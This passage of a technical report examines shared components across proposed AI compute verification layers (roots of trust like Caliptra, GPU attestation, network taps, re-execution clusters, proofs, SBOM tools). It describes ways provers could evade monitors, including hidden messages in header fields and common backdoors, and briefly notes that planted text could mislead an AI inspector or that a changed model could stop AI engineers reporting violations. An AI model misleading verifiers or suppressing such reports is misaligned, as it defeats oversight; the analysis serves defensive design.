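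Binarly then let the public upload firmware for testing. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 images tested in the first two months, or 7.8 per cent, contained a test key. People who upload firmware are not a representative sample, but the result is close to the original one. The problem also extended beyond AMI, since 61 images had a test key from Insyde and four had one from Phoenix.

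A public vulnerability notice had already described the problem in 2016, and the number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020 before rising again. Each company could regard the mistake as someone else's. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) lists AMI as "not affected" because it had supplied the keys only for development. Phoenix stated that every independent firmware supplier had at some time had a customer who failed to replace a test key. Nine of the 15 companies on the list, including Dell and Lenovo, had the status "unknown".

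Computer makers can remove a test key with a firmware update, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no test keys in devices released that year. The keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks the start-up firmware itself, are harder to replace because the computer maker permanently fuses a fingerprint of its key into the hardware. Several private Boot Guard keys have also leaked, and some firmware released in 2025 still used them.

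A verifier can easily check whether two computers share a Platform Key by reading the public half of the key on each machine and comparing them. Comparing the computers' programs might not reveal a shared key, because a key is data.

### Caliptra: an open root of trust

Caliptra is a root of trust that competitors have openly chosen to share, whereas the parts described so far spread mostly out of public view. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, which joined the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open chip designs, in December 2022. CHIPS Alliance (2022) announced that it would oversee publicly available design code and firmware for chip makers to build into their products. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* names central processors, graphics processors and accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, as the intended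 hosts.

Caliptra is a block within a larger chip, with its own small processor, encryption circuits and protected storage for keys. When the chip starts, the block runs code from read-only memory and then two stages of replaceable firmware (*Mjolnir*, 2026). Caliptra creates a cryptographic identity for the chip and signs attestations based on digital fingerprints of the firmware that the rest of the chip loads.

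Two chips with Caliptra differ even in this part because, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the chip maker has to supply the memory, the fuses and the source of random noise. A weak noise source in one company's chip would not affect another's. But the shared portion has grown. Version 2.0, from 2025, added a second processor to run firmware specific to each chip. Version 2.1, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced that October, added key management for storage drives, a feature Microsoft had developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

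Caliptra's main processor is an open design called VeeR, which anyone may use elsewhere. A chip maker could therefore reject Caliptra and still have VeeR in its own root of trust.

#### Which products contain it

It is hard to tell from public documents which chips on sale in late 2026 contain Caliptra. The clearest named case is a server security chip from the American company Axiado, which says it has integrated Caliptra and run a demonstration with servers based on AMD's EPYC Genoa and Turin processors. The demonstration does not mean that the AMD processors themselves contained Caliptra.

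Soon after the launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted, from conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require the design in all processors, networking chips and storage controllers for their data centres. Industry involvement has since widened. The conference programme that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published in August lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA in sessions related to Caliptra and VeeR, and covers work on version 2.2. But a company can help to develop a design years before selling a chip that includes it, so a verifier would need a declaration for each chip model.

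#### One design to inspect, one design to attack

Buyers of a closed root of trust have to rely on the manufacturer. *SYNFI* (2022) gives this as the reason for OpenTitan, an earlier open design. A government that distrusts AMD and NVIDIA can read Caliptra's code, simulate the circuits and commission its own review. Outside auditors have examined the design code, the read-only code and the firmware. The engineering organisation lowRISC has worked with Google and Microsoft to extend the tests. The firmware is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors of the kind found in the TPM reference code. If Infineon's library had been this open, someone might have noticed the formula it used to generate keys much sooner.

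Attackers can also read the code, as *SYNFI* points out about OpenTitan. A flaw that reviewers miss could let one attacker forge attestations from competing processors, as with the 2026 flaws in the TPM reference code. *Mjolnir* uses AI agents to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in the firmware and design code of roots of trust, including Caliptra, and attackers could use similar agents.

Rival governments might also disagree about who controls the design. Anyone may use Caliptra or contribute to it, but a committee of the four founding companies, all American, decides major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. A Chinese chip maker could fork the code to control later changes, but the fork would inherit any existing flaws.

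If reviewers find a mistake in Caliptra before manufacture, every chip maker can correct it at little cost. After manufacture, each company can still fix mistakes in the replaceable firmware by sending out an update, but a mistake in the read-only code or the circuits stays in every chip already made from that version, across all companies' products. A verifier therefore needs to know whether each chip contains Caliptra and, if so, which version.

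## Where AI verification systems share components

Most proposed AI verification systems do not exist yet, so nobody can inspect and compare their components. But researchers have described some designs in detail, and several would use products already on sale. Readers can use these descriptions to trace evidence from the device that captures it to the verdict on compliance, and to identify the software and hardware involved. Baker and colleagues propose technical layers that use on-chip features, network taps and analog sensors. Cryptographic proofs could replace some of the analysis that these layers need.

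### On-chip attestation

In the on-chip layer, the prover loads a job onto its AI chips and declares what the job is and where the model and data are in memory. Software on the machine either checks the declaration or records data for a later check, and the chips sign a certificate. The certificate is worthless if the machine is secretly running different software, so the machine has to attest to the software it runs.

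The closest product on the market is NVIDIA's confidential computing mode for its graphics processors (GPUs). Its firmware is closed, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) infers how it works on the H100 GPU from patents and intercepted communications. One security processor inside the GPU checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware. NVIDIA's driver, which runs on the server's main processor, opens an SPDM session with the GPU to agree on encryption keys. Another security processor appears to produce the attestation report, signed with a key derived from an identity fixed in the chip at manufacture.

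#### The GPU depends on an Intel or AMD processor

The GPU cannot provide this protection alone. Its driver has to run in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists two technologies for this, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The newer Blackwell GPUs have the same dependency. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on an Intel server, the verifier has to check both a statement from the processor and a report from the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both in one step, but a verifier who used it would also depend on Intel for the check.

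Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who compromises the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection, because that machine holds the sensitive code and data before the GPU does and can fully configure the GPU. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues exploited deterministic memory encryption, a design choice Intel and AMD share, to defeat both companies' protections and GPU attestation. Both companies responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Under an AI agreement, the prover would usually have that access.

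A verifier that required Intel servers at one site and AMD servers at another, to make the sites more independent, would still have the same GPU firmware, driver and attestation protocol at both. NVIDIA also specifies the same operating system for both kinds of server, Ubuntu 25.10 with Linux kernel 6.17 or later. Both may also use the same hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) gives the open-source hypervisor KVM as an example, and a security expert told Baker and colleagues that KVM would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

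The overlap can change from one release to the next. For servers with H100 GPUs, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* specify a modified 6.12 kernel on Intel and kernel 6.11 or later on AMD. The virtual machines run Ubuntu 24.04 in both cases.

### Network taps

The tap designed by Cankaya and colleagues sits between the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic and the data centre's internal network. To stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic, it overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry one and sends packets on at fixed times. It also calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover stores the traffic. If the verifier challenges a hash, the prover must supply the matching traffic to a secure facility, which recalculates the hash and repeats the AI work to check whether the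 output is the same.

Cankaya and colleagues recommend building the tap's hardware with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. They argue that a saboteur at the factory cannot know which circuit the chip will later contain. This is an advantage, but the software that turns a design into a configuration for the chip handles the complete circuit, and it often comes from the FPGA's maker. The tap's specification would also be public, so a saboteur would know roughly what to expect.

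At large data centres, some of the header processing would probably move to software on ordinary servers, perhaps one server for every few thousand AI chips. Those servers would need an operating system and network drivers, which a tap with fixed circuits could run without.

Cankaya and colleagues refer to a proposal for a secure facility in which the prover repeats the work using confidential computing. If that facility used NVIDIA's version, the tap layer would depend on the same GPU attestation as the on-chip layer. Baker and colleagues avoid this by excluding confidential computing from their off-chip layers. They prefer a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and secures, while the prover controls what information leaves it.

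### Analog sensors and re-execution

In the sensor layer, a power meter on each server's supply could show how many hours its chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that efficient software achieves. If a chip's peak speed is 1,000 units of work per hour and utilisation is 40 per cent, a declared job of 400,000 units should take 1,000 chip-hours. If the meters recorded 1,500 chip-hours, the prover has to account for the other 500.

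The meter can be simple, but its readings cannot establish whether the prover did the declared job, so the verifier re-runs randomly chosen parts of the job on trusted computers. Network taps also need re-execution, and Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters for both layers. If the layers use the same cluster, or two clusters with the same software, one flaw could make both accept the same false declaration, even if their sensors have nothing in common.

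#### Exact reruns need the prover's software

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft by the tap paper's lead author, lists what an exact rerun requires. The verifier has to know the type of chip, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), how the prover divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. It also needs the versions of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs), PyTorch (a widely used AI library) and some more specialised components.

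Running the same software versions as the prover makes its results easier to reproduce, but it also brings any flaws in that software into the trusted cluster. The same is true of hardware. Baker and colleagues warn that if the verifier re-runs the work on the prover's type of chip, a backdoor in that chip could defeat the purpose of off-chip checks.

Researchers have suggested that the prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's own hardware, or that the verifier could imitate the prover's chips in software. One person they interviewed estimated that imitation would take about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for very small samples. Cankaya has since reproduced the exact calculations of a model with four billion parameters this way, but describes the program as an unoptimised proof of concept.

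### ShadowMQ: a flaw copied among inference servers

A cluster that re-runs AI work might use an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly the same flaw in servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. These programs accepted messages in a Python format that can contain code, without checking who sent them. Anyone who could reach the relevant network connection could run their own code on the server.

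Oligo first noticed the flaw in Meta's software in 2024, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the root cause to that software. The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's server but does not say how it got there. NVIDIA's developers may have made the mistake independently, because the messaging library offers the unsafe method as a convenience and its documentation gives little warning.

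Meta fixed its software in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA in May 2025, and Modular in June 2025. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's server, a research project, was still vulnerable. Meta and Modular adopted safer message formats, NVIDIA added a way to authenticate messages, and vLLM made a newer engine the default. Because these repairs differed, an auditor who compared only the repaired versions could miss that the older ones had the same flaw.

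If three parties had each chosen server software for re-execution in early 2025, and had picked vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM for variety, all three clusters would have had the same security flaw. Rival states could also choose the same software, since SGLang's list of users includes xAI, NVIDIA and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Cutting the clusters off from outside networks would have made the flaw much harder to exploit, because an attacker would first have needed control of another machine inside the network.

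### Cryptographic proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the computer that does the calculation. The prover's software translates the model's calculation into equations and produces a proof that the declared input led to the declared output. The verifier checks the proof with a separate program. A faulty GPU might prevent the prover from completing the proof, but should not make a false proof pass. The verifier still relies on the checking program, the translation into equations and the proof method.

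Proofs are slow to produce, so Cankaya's overview treats them as a possible later replacement for re-execution. It cites zkLLM, a tool that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens (pieces of text). At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If the verifier chose the requests at random and every proof passed, it could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

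That confidence is unjustified if the checking program accepts forged proofs, as libraries with the Frozen Heart flaws could. A prover who can forge one proof can probably forge all 11,000. Verifiers could reduce this risk by using different proof methods, and a survey cited in the overview covers 25 open-source frameworks of four main types. However, two frameworks may share code for hashing or arithmetic.

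Proofs also need a trustworthy record of what the prover did, which in Cankaya's overview comes from the network taps. A prover who defeats the taps could submit valid proofs about an incomplete record, and re-execution from the same record would not reveal the missing work either.

### Overlaps by type of component

An overlap counts as documented here if a product document or published design names the shared component, and as inferred if it follows only from common engineering practice.

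| Component type | On-chip attestation | Network taps | Sensors with re-execution | Cryptographic proofs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Ubuntu Linux | Possibly none in the tap; probably Linux for analysis | Probably Linux | Probably Linux | Documented between Intel and AMD servers; inferred between layers |
| Cryptographic library | Signatures and encryption | Hashing, and decryption of stored traffic | Checks on hashes and signatures | Proof library, including hashing | Inferred |
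| Attestation protocol | SPDM | None in the tap; perhaps SPDM for analysis | None needed if the verifier secures the cluster | None needed | Documented between Intel and AMD servers with NVIDIA GPUs; inferred between layers |
| Root of trust | NVIDIA's, plus Intel's or AMD's | Each party's own devices | Start-up hardware of the trusted cluster | Start-up hardware of the checking computer | Documented dependency of the GPU on the processor; inferred between layers |
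| Chip design tools | Tools for processors and GPUs | Tools for FPGAs | Tools for the cluster's chips | Tools for the checking computer's chips | Inferred |
| AI software | NVIDIA's driver and CUDA | CUDA and PyTorch for analysis | CUDA and PyTorch | CUDA in some tools that create proofs | Documented between the analysis of taps and sensors if both use exact reruns |

Some entries matter more than others. For example, a fault in CUDA could make a rerun give a wrong result, but it should not make a false proof pass. The design-tool row is the most uncertain because chip makers rarely publish which tools they used.

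### Recent designs that seek independence

In an overview now at version 0.2, Cankaya rejects any system that depends on a single chain of trust. Cankaya recommends building each network tap from several simple devices with different supply chains and comparing their hashes. For analysis, Cankaya proposes at least three clusters inside the prover's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same evidence and produces its own verdict. If the verdicts differ, no result leaves the facility and the parties investigate.

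The overview says the clusters should have independently sourced components and should not share "(too much) code", but it doesn't define how much is too much. The ShadowMQ case shows that even a small amount of shared code can matter. The overview also suggests using AI agents to judge whether recorded work broke the rules, and cites an experimental inspector built on Anthropic's Claude. If all three clusters ran the same model, text planted in the evidence to mislead that model might mislead all three.

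One feature of the design reduces the need to trust the AI hardware. A small, simple computer gives the declared inputs to a fast but untrusted machine and withholds the output that the prover declared, so the fast machine cannot just copy it. Withholding the output would not help if the machine and the prover's own chips had the same backdoor and produced the same false output.

#### What the splitters and coin flips protect

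The June 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues applies similar ideas to the tap. Their device has no processor that both parties must trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide light between two fibres, give each party a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The prover can recalculate every hash and confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else.

But this comparison mainly protects the prover's secrets. If the prover knows of a backdoor in the verifier's hashing device and uses it to falsify the record, the prover has no reason to report the error. The verifier is better protected if it also receives hashes from a third party's device without the same backdoor.

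The tap also needs random numbers to overwrite the packet headers, and neither party should be able to choose them. Each party's device therefore commits to a number before either reveals one, and the tap combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers is. If both devices contain the same weak random number generator, somebody who knows its weakness could predict both numbers and therefore the result.

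Neither design has been tested, and the two are not independent support for the approach, since Cankaya wrote one and is the lead author of the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small demonstration could consist of one inference server, an FPGA-based tap and a verification server.

### Devices made separately by each country

Cankaya's overview treats any chip as untrusted unless the party relying on it made and assembled it domestically. This rule protects against tampering at a foreign factory or a swap during shipping. But a domestic factory can still produce a chip that was designed with foreign tools or contains a licensed IP core. Two countries could each make their own tap and still use the same company's design software.

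Hashing circuits are fairly small and published designs exist, so each country could write its own, though both might copy the same design to save time. The transceivers that turn light into digital data are harder to develop independently because they need sophisticated signal processors. The overview estimates that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one party has to trust them. Two countries in a hurry might well buy them from the same supplier.

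Two chips can have similar architectures without sharing a design. The security processors in NVIDIA's GPUs and Caliptra's main processor all use RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute, but different teams can build RISC-V processors with no circuits in common. An auditor who finds that two chips use RISC-V should therefore check whether they also share a core.

Protocol code may be the hardest to keep separate, because the taps must produce identical hashes. If two taps group packets differently before hashing them, the hashes will not match and the parties will have to investigate a false alarm. Both teams therefore have to follow the same detailed specification, and a reference implementation would make their work easier.

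As with SPDM, the specification itself could have a gap. It has to list the header fields that the tap overwrites, and if it omits one, the prover could hide messages in that field. The hashes cover only the packets' contents, so every country's tap could let the messages through and all their hashes would still agree.

Baker and colleagues recommend common device designs, which would help assure the prover that a monitor is not a spying device but would also mean more shared components. As a compromise, the parties could agree on a common design for the optical parts, which are simple enough to inspect, and develop the hashing devices separately.

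### Common records in the personnel layers

The personnel layers share fewer technical parts with the other layers, but they use some of the same records. Baker and colleagues suggest that interviewers ask employees to check the prover's declarations, or to provide information that should match them. The technical layers test the same declarations.

A prover who controlled how people viewed these records could show employees an accurate declaration and give the verifier's analysts a false one. The employees would honestly confirm what they saw. To prevent this, the verifier could compare a hash of the version shown to employees with a hash of the version under test.

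The verifier would also need a secure computer system to record its findings. If one system held the results from every layer, an intruder might be able to identify a whistleblower and delete an alarm from a tap. Separate systems would reduce this risk but make it harder for analysts to notice connections between reports.

Intelligence agencies may rely on flaws in the prover's computers to gather evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that better security for AI systems could make this harder, so repairing a shared component might strengthen the technical layers while weakening the intelligence layer.

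The personnel layers could become more technical as AI takes over engineering work and fewer people can notice a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest developers could be required to train the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. If all of a company's AI engineers ran on the same model, a single change to that model could stop all of them from reporting violations.

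## Listing the components actually present

To find out which parts two devices share, an auditor first needs a list of the parts in each. Vendors can supply lists, but they often don't know every part in their own products, as the response to the 2025 TPM flaw suggested. A vendor in a rival state might also be ordered to omit something. The auditor should therefore make a second list by examining the devices, and ask the vendor to explain every difference.

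### A sample SBOM entry

A software bill of materials is usually a file in one of two standard formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, print part of one for deepface, an open-source project. Here is one of its components, slightly shortened:

```
"name": "facenet-pytorch",
"version": "2.5.3",
"purl": "pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3",
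"licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "MIT" } } ]
```

The first two lines give the library's name and release. The third is a package URL, which also identifies the collection the package came from, here PyPI. The URL helps a program match the same package across two lists. The last line gives the licence.

The entry has no hash of the library's files. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether a device contains the published version 2.5.3 or an altered copy with the same name.

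The stage at which a list is made also matters. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports that US and German guidance distinguishes six types of SBOM, ranging from one based on the design to one based on the running program. Lists made from source code are widely used (*sbom-unifier*, 2026), but such a list for OpenSSH would have missed the backdoored xz library. For a finished device, the auditor needs a list made from the installed files and checked against what the programs load.

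### What the rules require in late 2026

On 29 July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries, not including China, published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It sets out 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as who made it, with which tool and at what stage. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and relationships to other components. The SBOM should cover transitive dependencies. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether that information is unknown or deliberately withheld, which would give an auditor a starting point for questions.

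This guidance creates no legal duty. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* describes a January 2026 White House budget office memorandum that lets federal agencies require SBOMs in their contracts but does not oblige them to.

The European Union's stricter Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's technical documentation to include an SBOM, with full compliance due in December 2027. However, the SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, so it could leave out software such as Log4j, which was usually a deeper dependency.

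#### What the rules leave out

A footnote in CISA's guidance suggests that whoever lists the components may record copied code as if it were a fork. The guidance defines a dependency as something a component needs to operate, so build tools are mostly absent. This definition excludes compilers and the scanner through which attackers apparently reached LiteLLM.

No required field covers ancestry either, so an entry for LibreSSL could have every required field filled in without mentioning OpenSSL. CycloneDX has optional fields for a component's ancestors. Authors may also leave out files that are not code, which could include signing keys like the test keys behind PKfail.

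The word "component" has several official definitions. Reichmann and colleagues compared definitions and concluded that code loaded while a program runs counts as a component under the German cybersecurity agency's definition, but not under the Cyber Resilience Act's. Two parties using different definitions could therefore honestly produce different lists for the same device.

CISA's guidance excludes checks for completeness, though it suggests that organisations can use binary analysis to find unlisted components. An AI agreement would need stricter requirements.

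### What an HBOM adds

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists physical parts such as circuit boards, memory and chips, usually with each part's manufacturer and model number. It can show that two devices contain the same TPM, which their SBOMs might not list. It can also include a part's history. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports a proposal by AMD's Prabhu Jayanna for collecting evidence of where a chip came from, how it was built and whether anyone altered it afterwards.

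Some military buyers already expect this level of detail. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) tells companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, to document components throughout their supply chains.

An HBOM typically lists a chip as a single part, so it omits the licensed cores inside. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* quotes an expert who sees little transparency about the security of these cores and points to SA-EDI, a standard that lets their designers pass security information to chip makers. An HBOM also doesn't show which software a chip runs. Among products with the same Infineon chip, the software determined which ones had the EUCLEAK flaw.

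### How far SBOM tools agree

Automatic tools produce most SBOMs, and their results for the same software often differ greatly. Wang and colleagues ran six of them on 3,287 projects. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of packages that both had found by the length of the longer list. This overlap averaged 7.8 per cent for projects in C and C++, 10.1 per cent for Python and 12.8 per cent for Java. One pair, Syft and cdxgen, reached 64 per cent on Java, while another pair had almost no packages in common on Python.

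These averages show that the list depends heavily on the choice of tool, though most of the entries may still be correct. If one tool lists ten packages and another lists the same ten plus ninety more, they score only 10 per cent. The list also depends on the tool's version. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment a year later, the tools' new lists matched their earlier ones only about half the time on average.

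In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Prado, Boinot and colleagues looked for the causes. They ran three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package installed.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript packages found | Share of Rust packages found |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
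| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures were low largely because Syft and Trivy often deliberately leave out packages that developers use only for building or testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 needed only for development. That may suit a company looking for flaws in its running software, but an auditor looking for shared build tools needs the development packages too.

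Without a lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists, which a careless auditor could mistake for evidence that a program had no dependencies. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field. Microsoft's tool, one of the six that Wang and colleagues tested, did so for 62 to 93 per cent of packages, depending on the language. But even a complete supplier field would name only an organisation or project, so it would not show that one person, such as Jia Tan, had written code for two libraries.

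Reichmann and colleagues tested five tools on small programs in six languages. The tools were good at finding packages installed by a package manager, but missed almost all the code that entered during the build or at runtime. This is a serious gap for verification equipment, because libraries often enter firmware through static linking during the build.

Attackers can also target the tools, as they did with the Trivy scanner before the LiteLLM incident. Two rivals who both used Trivy for their inventories would share a dependency in the audit itself. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), cites research showing that attackers can manipulate an SBOM by exploiting the way tools misread package files. Each party should run several tools and test them first on software whose contents it already knows.

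### Unpacking firmware

Most SBOM tools rely on package records, which finished devices often lack. The auditor then has to work from the firmware. Copying the firmware from the device's memory is safer than downloading it from the vendor, because the two versions may differ.

A firmware image usually contains compressed files packed one after another. Programs such as Binwalk recognise the byte patterns that mark the start of common file types and extract the files. *UniBOM* (2025) combines Binwalk with tools that produce an SBOM and check it for known vulnerabilities. If the image contains a package manager's records, the auditor can use them to identify many of the components.

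The results vary widely between devices. *Toward Cybersecurity Testing and Monitoring of IoT Ecosystems* (2025) reports an attempt to make SBOMs from firmware alone. The process was still mainly manual, and its developers expected the lists to be incomplete.

Encryption defeats this method because encrypted data has no recognisable patterns. It also stopped Quarkslab from analysing TPM updates. Under an agreement, the vendor could supply an unencrypted image, but the auditor would have to confirm that the device runs that image. If the builds are reproducible, the auditor could instead rebuild the firmware from source and compare the results.

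### Identifying libraries in compiled code

Once the auditor has the program files, some dependencies are easy to find. On Linux, a program file has a section listing the libraries it loads when it runs. Statically linked libraries in C or C++ leave no such record, so the auditor has to recognise them by their contents.

#### Matching against known libraries

One approach is to build a database from known libraries. A program compiles each library and records features such as its function names, the text it contains and the pattern of calls between its functions. It then looks for the same features in the unknown file.

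Compiler settings can make a library harder to recognise in a compiled file. An optimising compiler may merge a small function into the one that calls it, remove unused code or choose different instructions, so the same source code can produce quite different files. The files also differ between processors with different instruction sets. The database of known libraries therefore needs several builds of each one, and a library built with unusual settings may still go unrecognised.

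A larger weakness is that a matching tool can recognise only what its database contains. One such tool, BLADE, did well in its developers' own test, but they had made sure its database included every library tested. In *RelicBOM*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 1,173 Debian program files whose components were missing from the databases of BLADE and another tool, CVE Binary Tool. BLADE identified three of them, or 0.3 per cent, and three other tools identified at most one each.

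Verification devices will probably contain a lot of custom code that no public database covers. An auditor with access to both rivals' devices can partly avoid this problem by matching their files directly against each other, which can reveal a shared function even if nobody knows where it came from.

#### Reading the text inside a program

Compiled programs often still contain readable text, such as error messages, copyright notices and the names of folders on the developer's computer. The tool from Yu and colleagues gives this text to a language model, which suggests components and versions the program may contain. Fixed rules then check each suggestion against the file and reject any that the file does not support.

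The second step is necessary because the text can name libraries that are not built into the program. The text in an astronomy program called wcsinfo mentioned the program's own project, a library built into it, and other libraries that the program only loaded. The language model also suggested a related library that the text did not mention. Without the checks, the tool reported more than six components per file instead of about one.

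The tool identified the right component in 39.6 per cent of the 1,173 files, and 78.7 per cent of its entries were correct. It gave the right version for 44.5 per cent of the components it found. One difficulty was that 198 of the files contained no mention of their own project. On 101 firmware images from security appliances and cars, the tool reported 193 products, of which 148 were missing from the results of two established scanners. Nobody had a complete list of what these images contained, so this result shows how much the scanners may miss but not how accurate the new tool is on firmware.

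All these tests used ordinary software whose makers had no reason to hide anything. A prover who wanted to conceal a library could delete its name and copyright notice before compiling it, or insert the name of a different library. Function matching would be harder to fool than text matching, but a determined prover could change the functions too.

### Finding copied source code

If a party shares its source code, the auditor can look for copied code more directly. The auditor can start by searching for copyright notices and for comments like the one that showed SGLang's developers had adapted a file from vLLM. Copying appears to be common. An industry study cited by Reichmann and colleagues classed 12.3 per cent of lines in a large sample of GitHub code as copied and pasted in 2024.

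To find copies without such comments, a program can remove spacing and comments from each function, replace the variable names with placeholders and calculate a hash of the result. Two functions that differ only in those ways will have the same hash. To find edited copies, the program compares smaller fragments and reports how many match. Short, routine functions may match by chance, so an auditor should look for several distinctive matches and then use the projects' histories to see which code is older.

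This kind of search can miss a function that has been thoroughly rewritten or translated into another programming language. The new version may still have the original mistake, as happened with the SPDM library and its Rust counterpart.

Ordinary SBOM tools use much cruder methods. For example, cdxgen finds libraries copied into a project by looking for file names that seem to contain a name and a version number. Prado and colleagues found 786 entries produced this way in the JavaScript projects, all with the tool's lowest confidence score. Some were nonsense, such as a package called "for" with the version "license". This method also misses any library whose files have been renamed.

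### Inspecting chips

A chip's design code is the best place to look for shared cores because it still contains names, comments and the division into blocks. Companies other than the chip maker may also hold the code. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how a design's owner may give it to an outside design house to produce the layout.

#### Comparing design code

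Auditors can compare chip design code much as they compare software, by removing names and comments and matching one block at a time. They need the chip makers' cooperation, and licensors may have encrypted some cores. If two chip makers have encrypted files with the same hash, they have the same core. They may still have the same core if the hashes differ, since the licensor may have encrypted each customer's copy differently.

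Recognising a core is easier than finding a backdoor in it. Waksman describes a tool, FANCI, that analyses design code for malicious circuits before manufacture. Because an attacker might get around any one method, Waksman combines FANCI with circuits that disrupt hidden triggers while the chip is running. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can remain undetected in chips already in use, and that the usual methods of checking a design still take a lot of labour.

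#### Imaging a finished chip

A laboratory can check a finished chip by removing its layers one at a time, photographing each under an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. This can reveal circuits that the factory added or changed, which a check of the design code would miss.

Imaging is less useful for finding shared cores. If two chip makers license the same finished layout, it will look the same in both chips, but if they license the same code, their design tools will probably arrange the gates differently. The auditor then has to work out each circuit from the images before comparing them, which is an enormous job for an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors.

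Imaging can also miss some sabotage. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Cankaya and colleagues mention two examples from the survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026). A factory can alter the doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine how silicon conducts, without changing the visible shape of the circuit. Somebody can also replace the die, the piece of silicon inside the package, in only some of the chips.

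Imaging destroys the chip, so a laboratory has to examine a random sample rather than the chips that will be in use. If 1 per cent of a large batch contained a replaced die, a sample of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, but imaging that many would be slow and expensive. If every chip had the same altered design, imaging one would be enough, provided the laboratory recognised the alteration.

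A forum discussion, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, suggests registering all the chips in a batch, including some altered on purpose, and using public random numbers to select a sample. If a laboratory missed the altered chips, its clean results would be shown to be unreliable. One unsolved problem is how to prove which chip a laboratory has destroyed. Without that proof, a dishonest laboratory could make false accusations.

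#### Which chips to check most closely

Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several techniques, because no single one gives enough protection, and applying the strictest checks to the chips where an attack would do the most damage. In a verification system, those would include the roots of trust and the chips that hash network traffic. They also suggest that neutral organisations could do the checking, with methods for sharing data that protect companies' secrets.

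This is best done before the chips are installed, because software updates cannot remove this kind of sabotage. Baker and colleagues expect that on-chip verification will probably have design flaws that take a major effort to repair, possibly replacing millions of AI chips.

### What the inventory should record

An inventory for AI verification needs more than a standard SBOM and HBOM. Each entry should show whether the vendor declared the component, the auditor observed it, or a tool inferred it, along with the tool's name and version. The inventory should also list anything that remains unknown or that a party has refused to disclose.

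| What to record | Case that shows why | How to check the vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every software component, including transitive dependencies, with its version and hash | Log4Shell | Extract and hash the files on the device |
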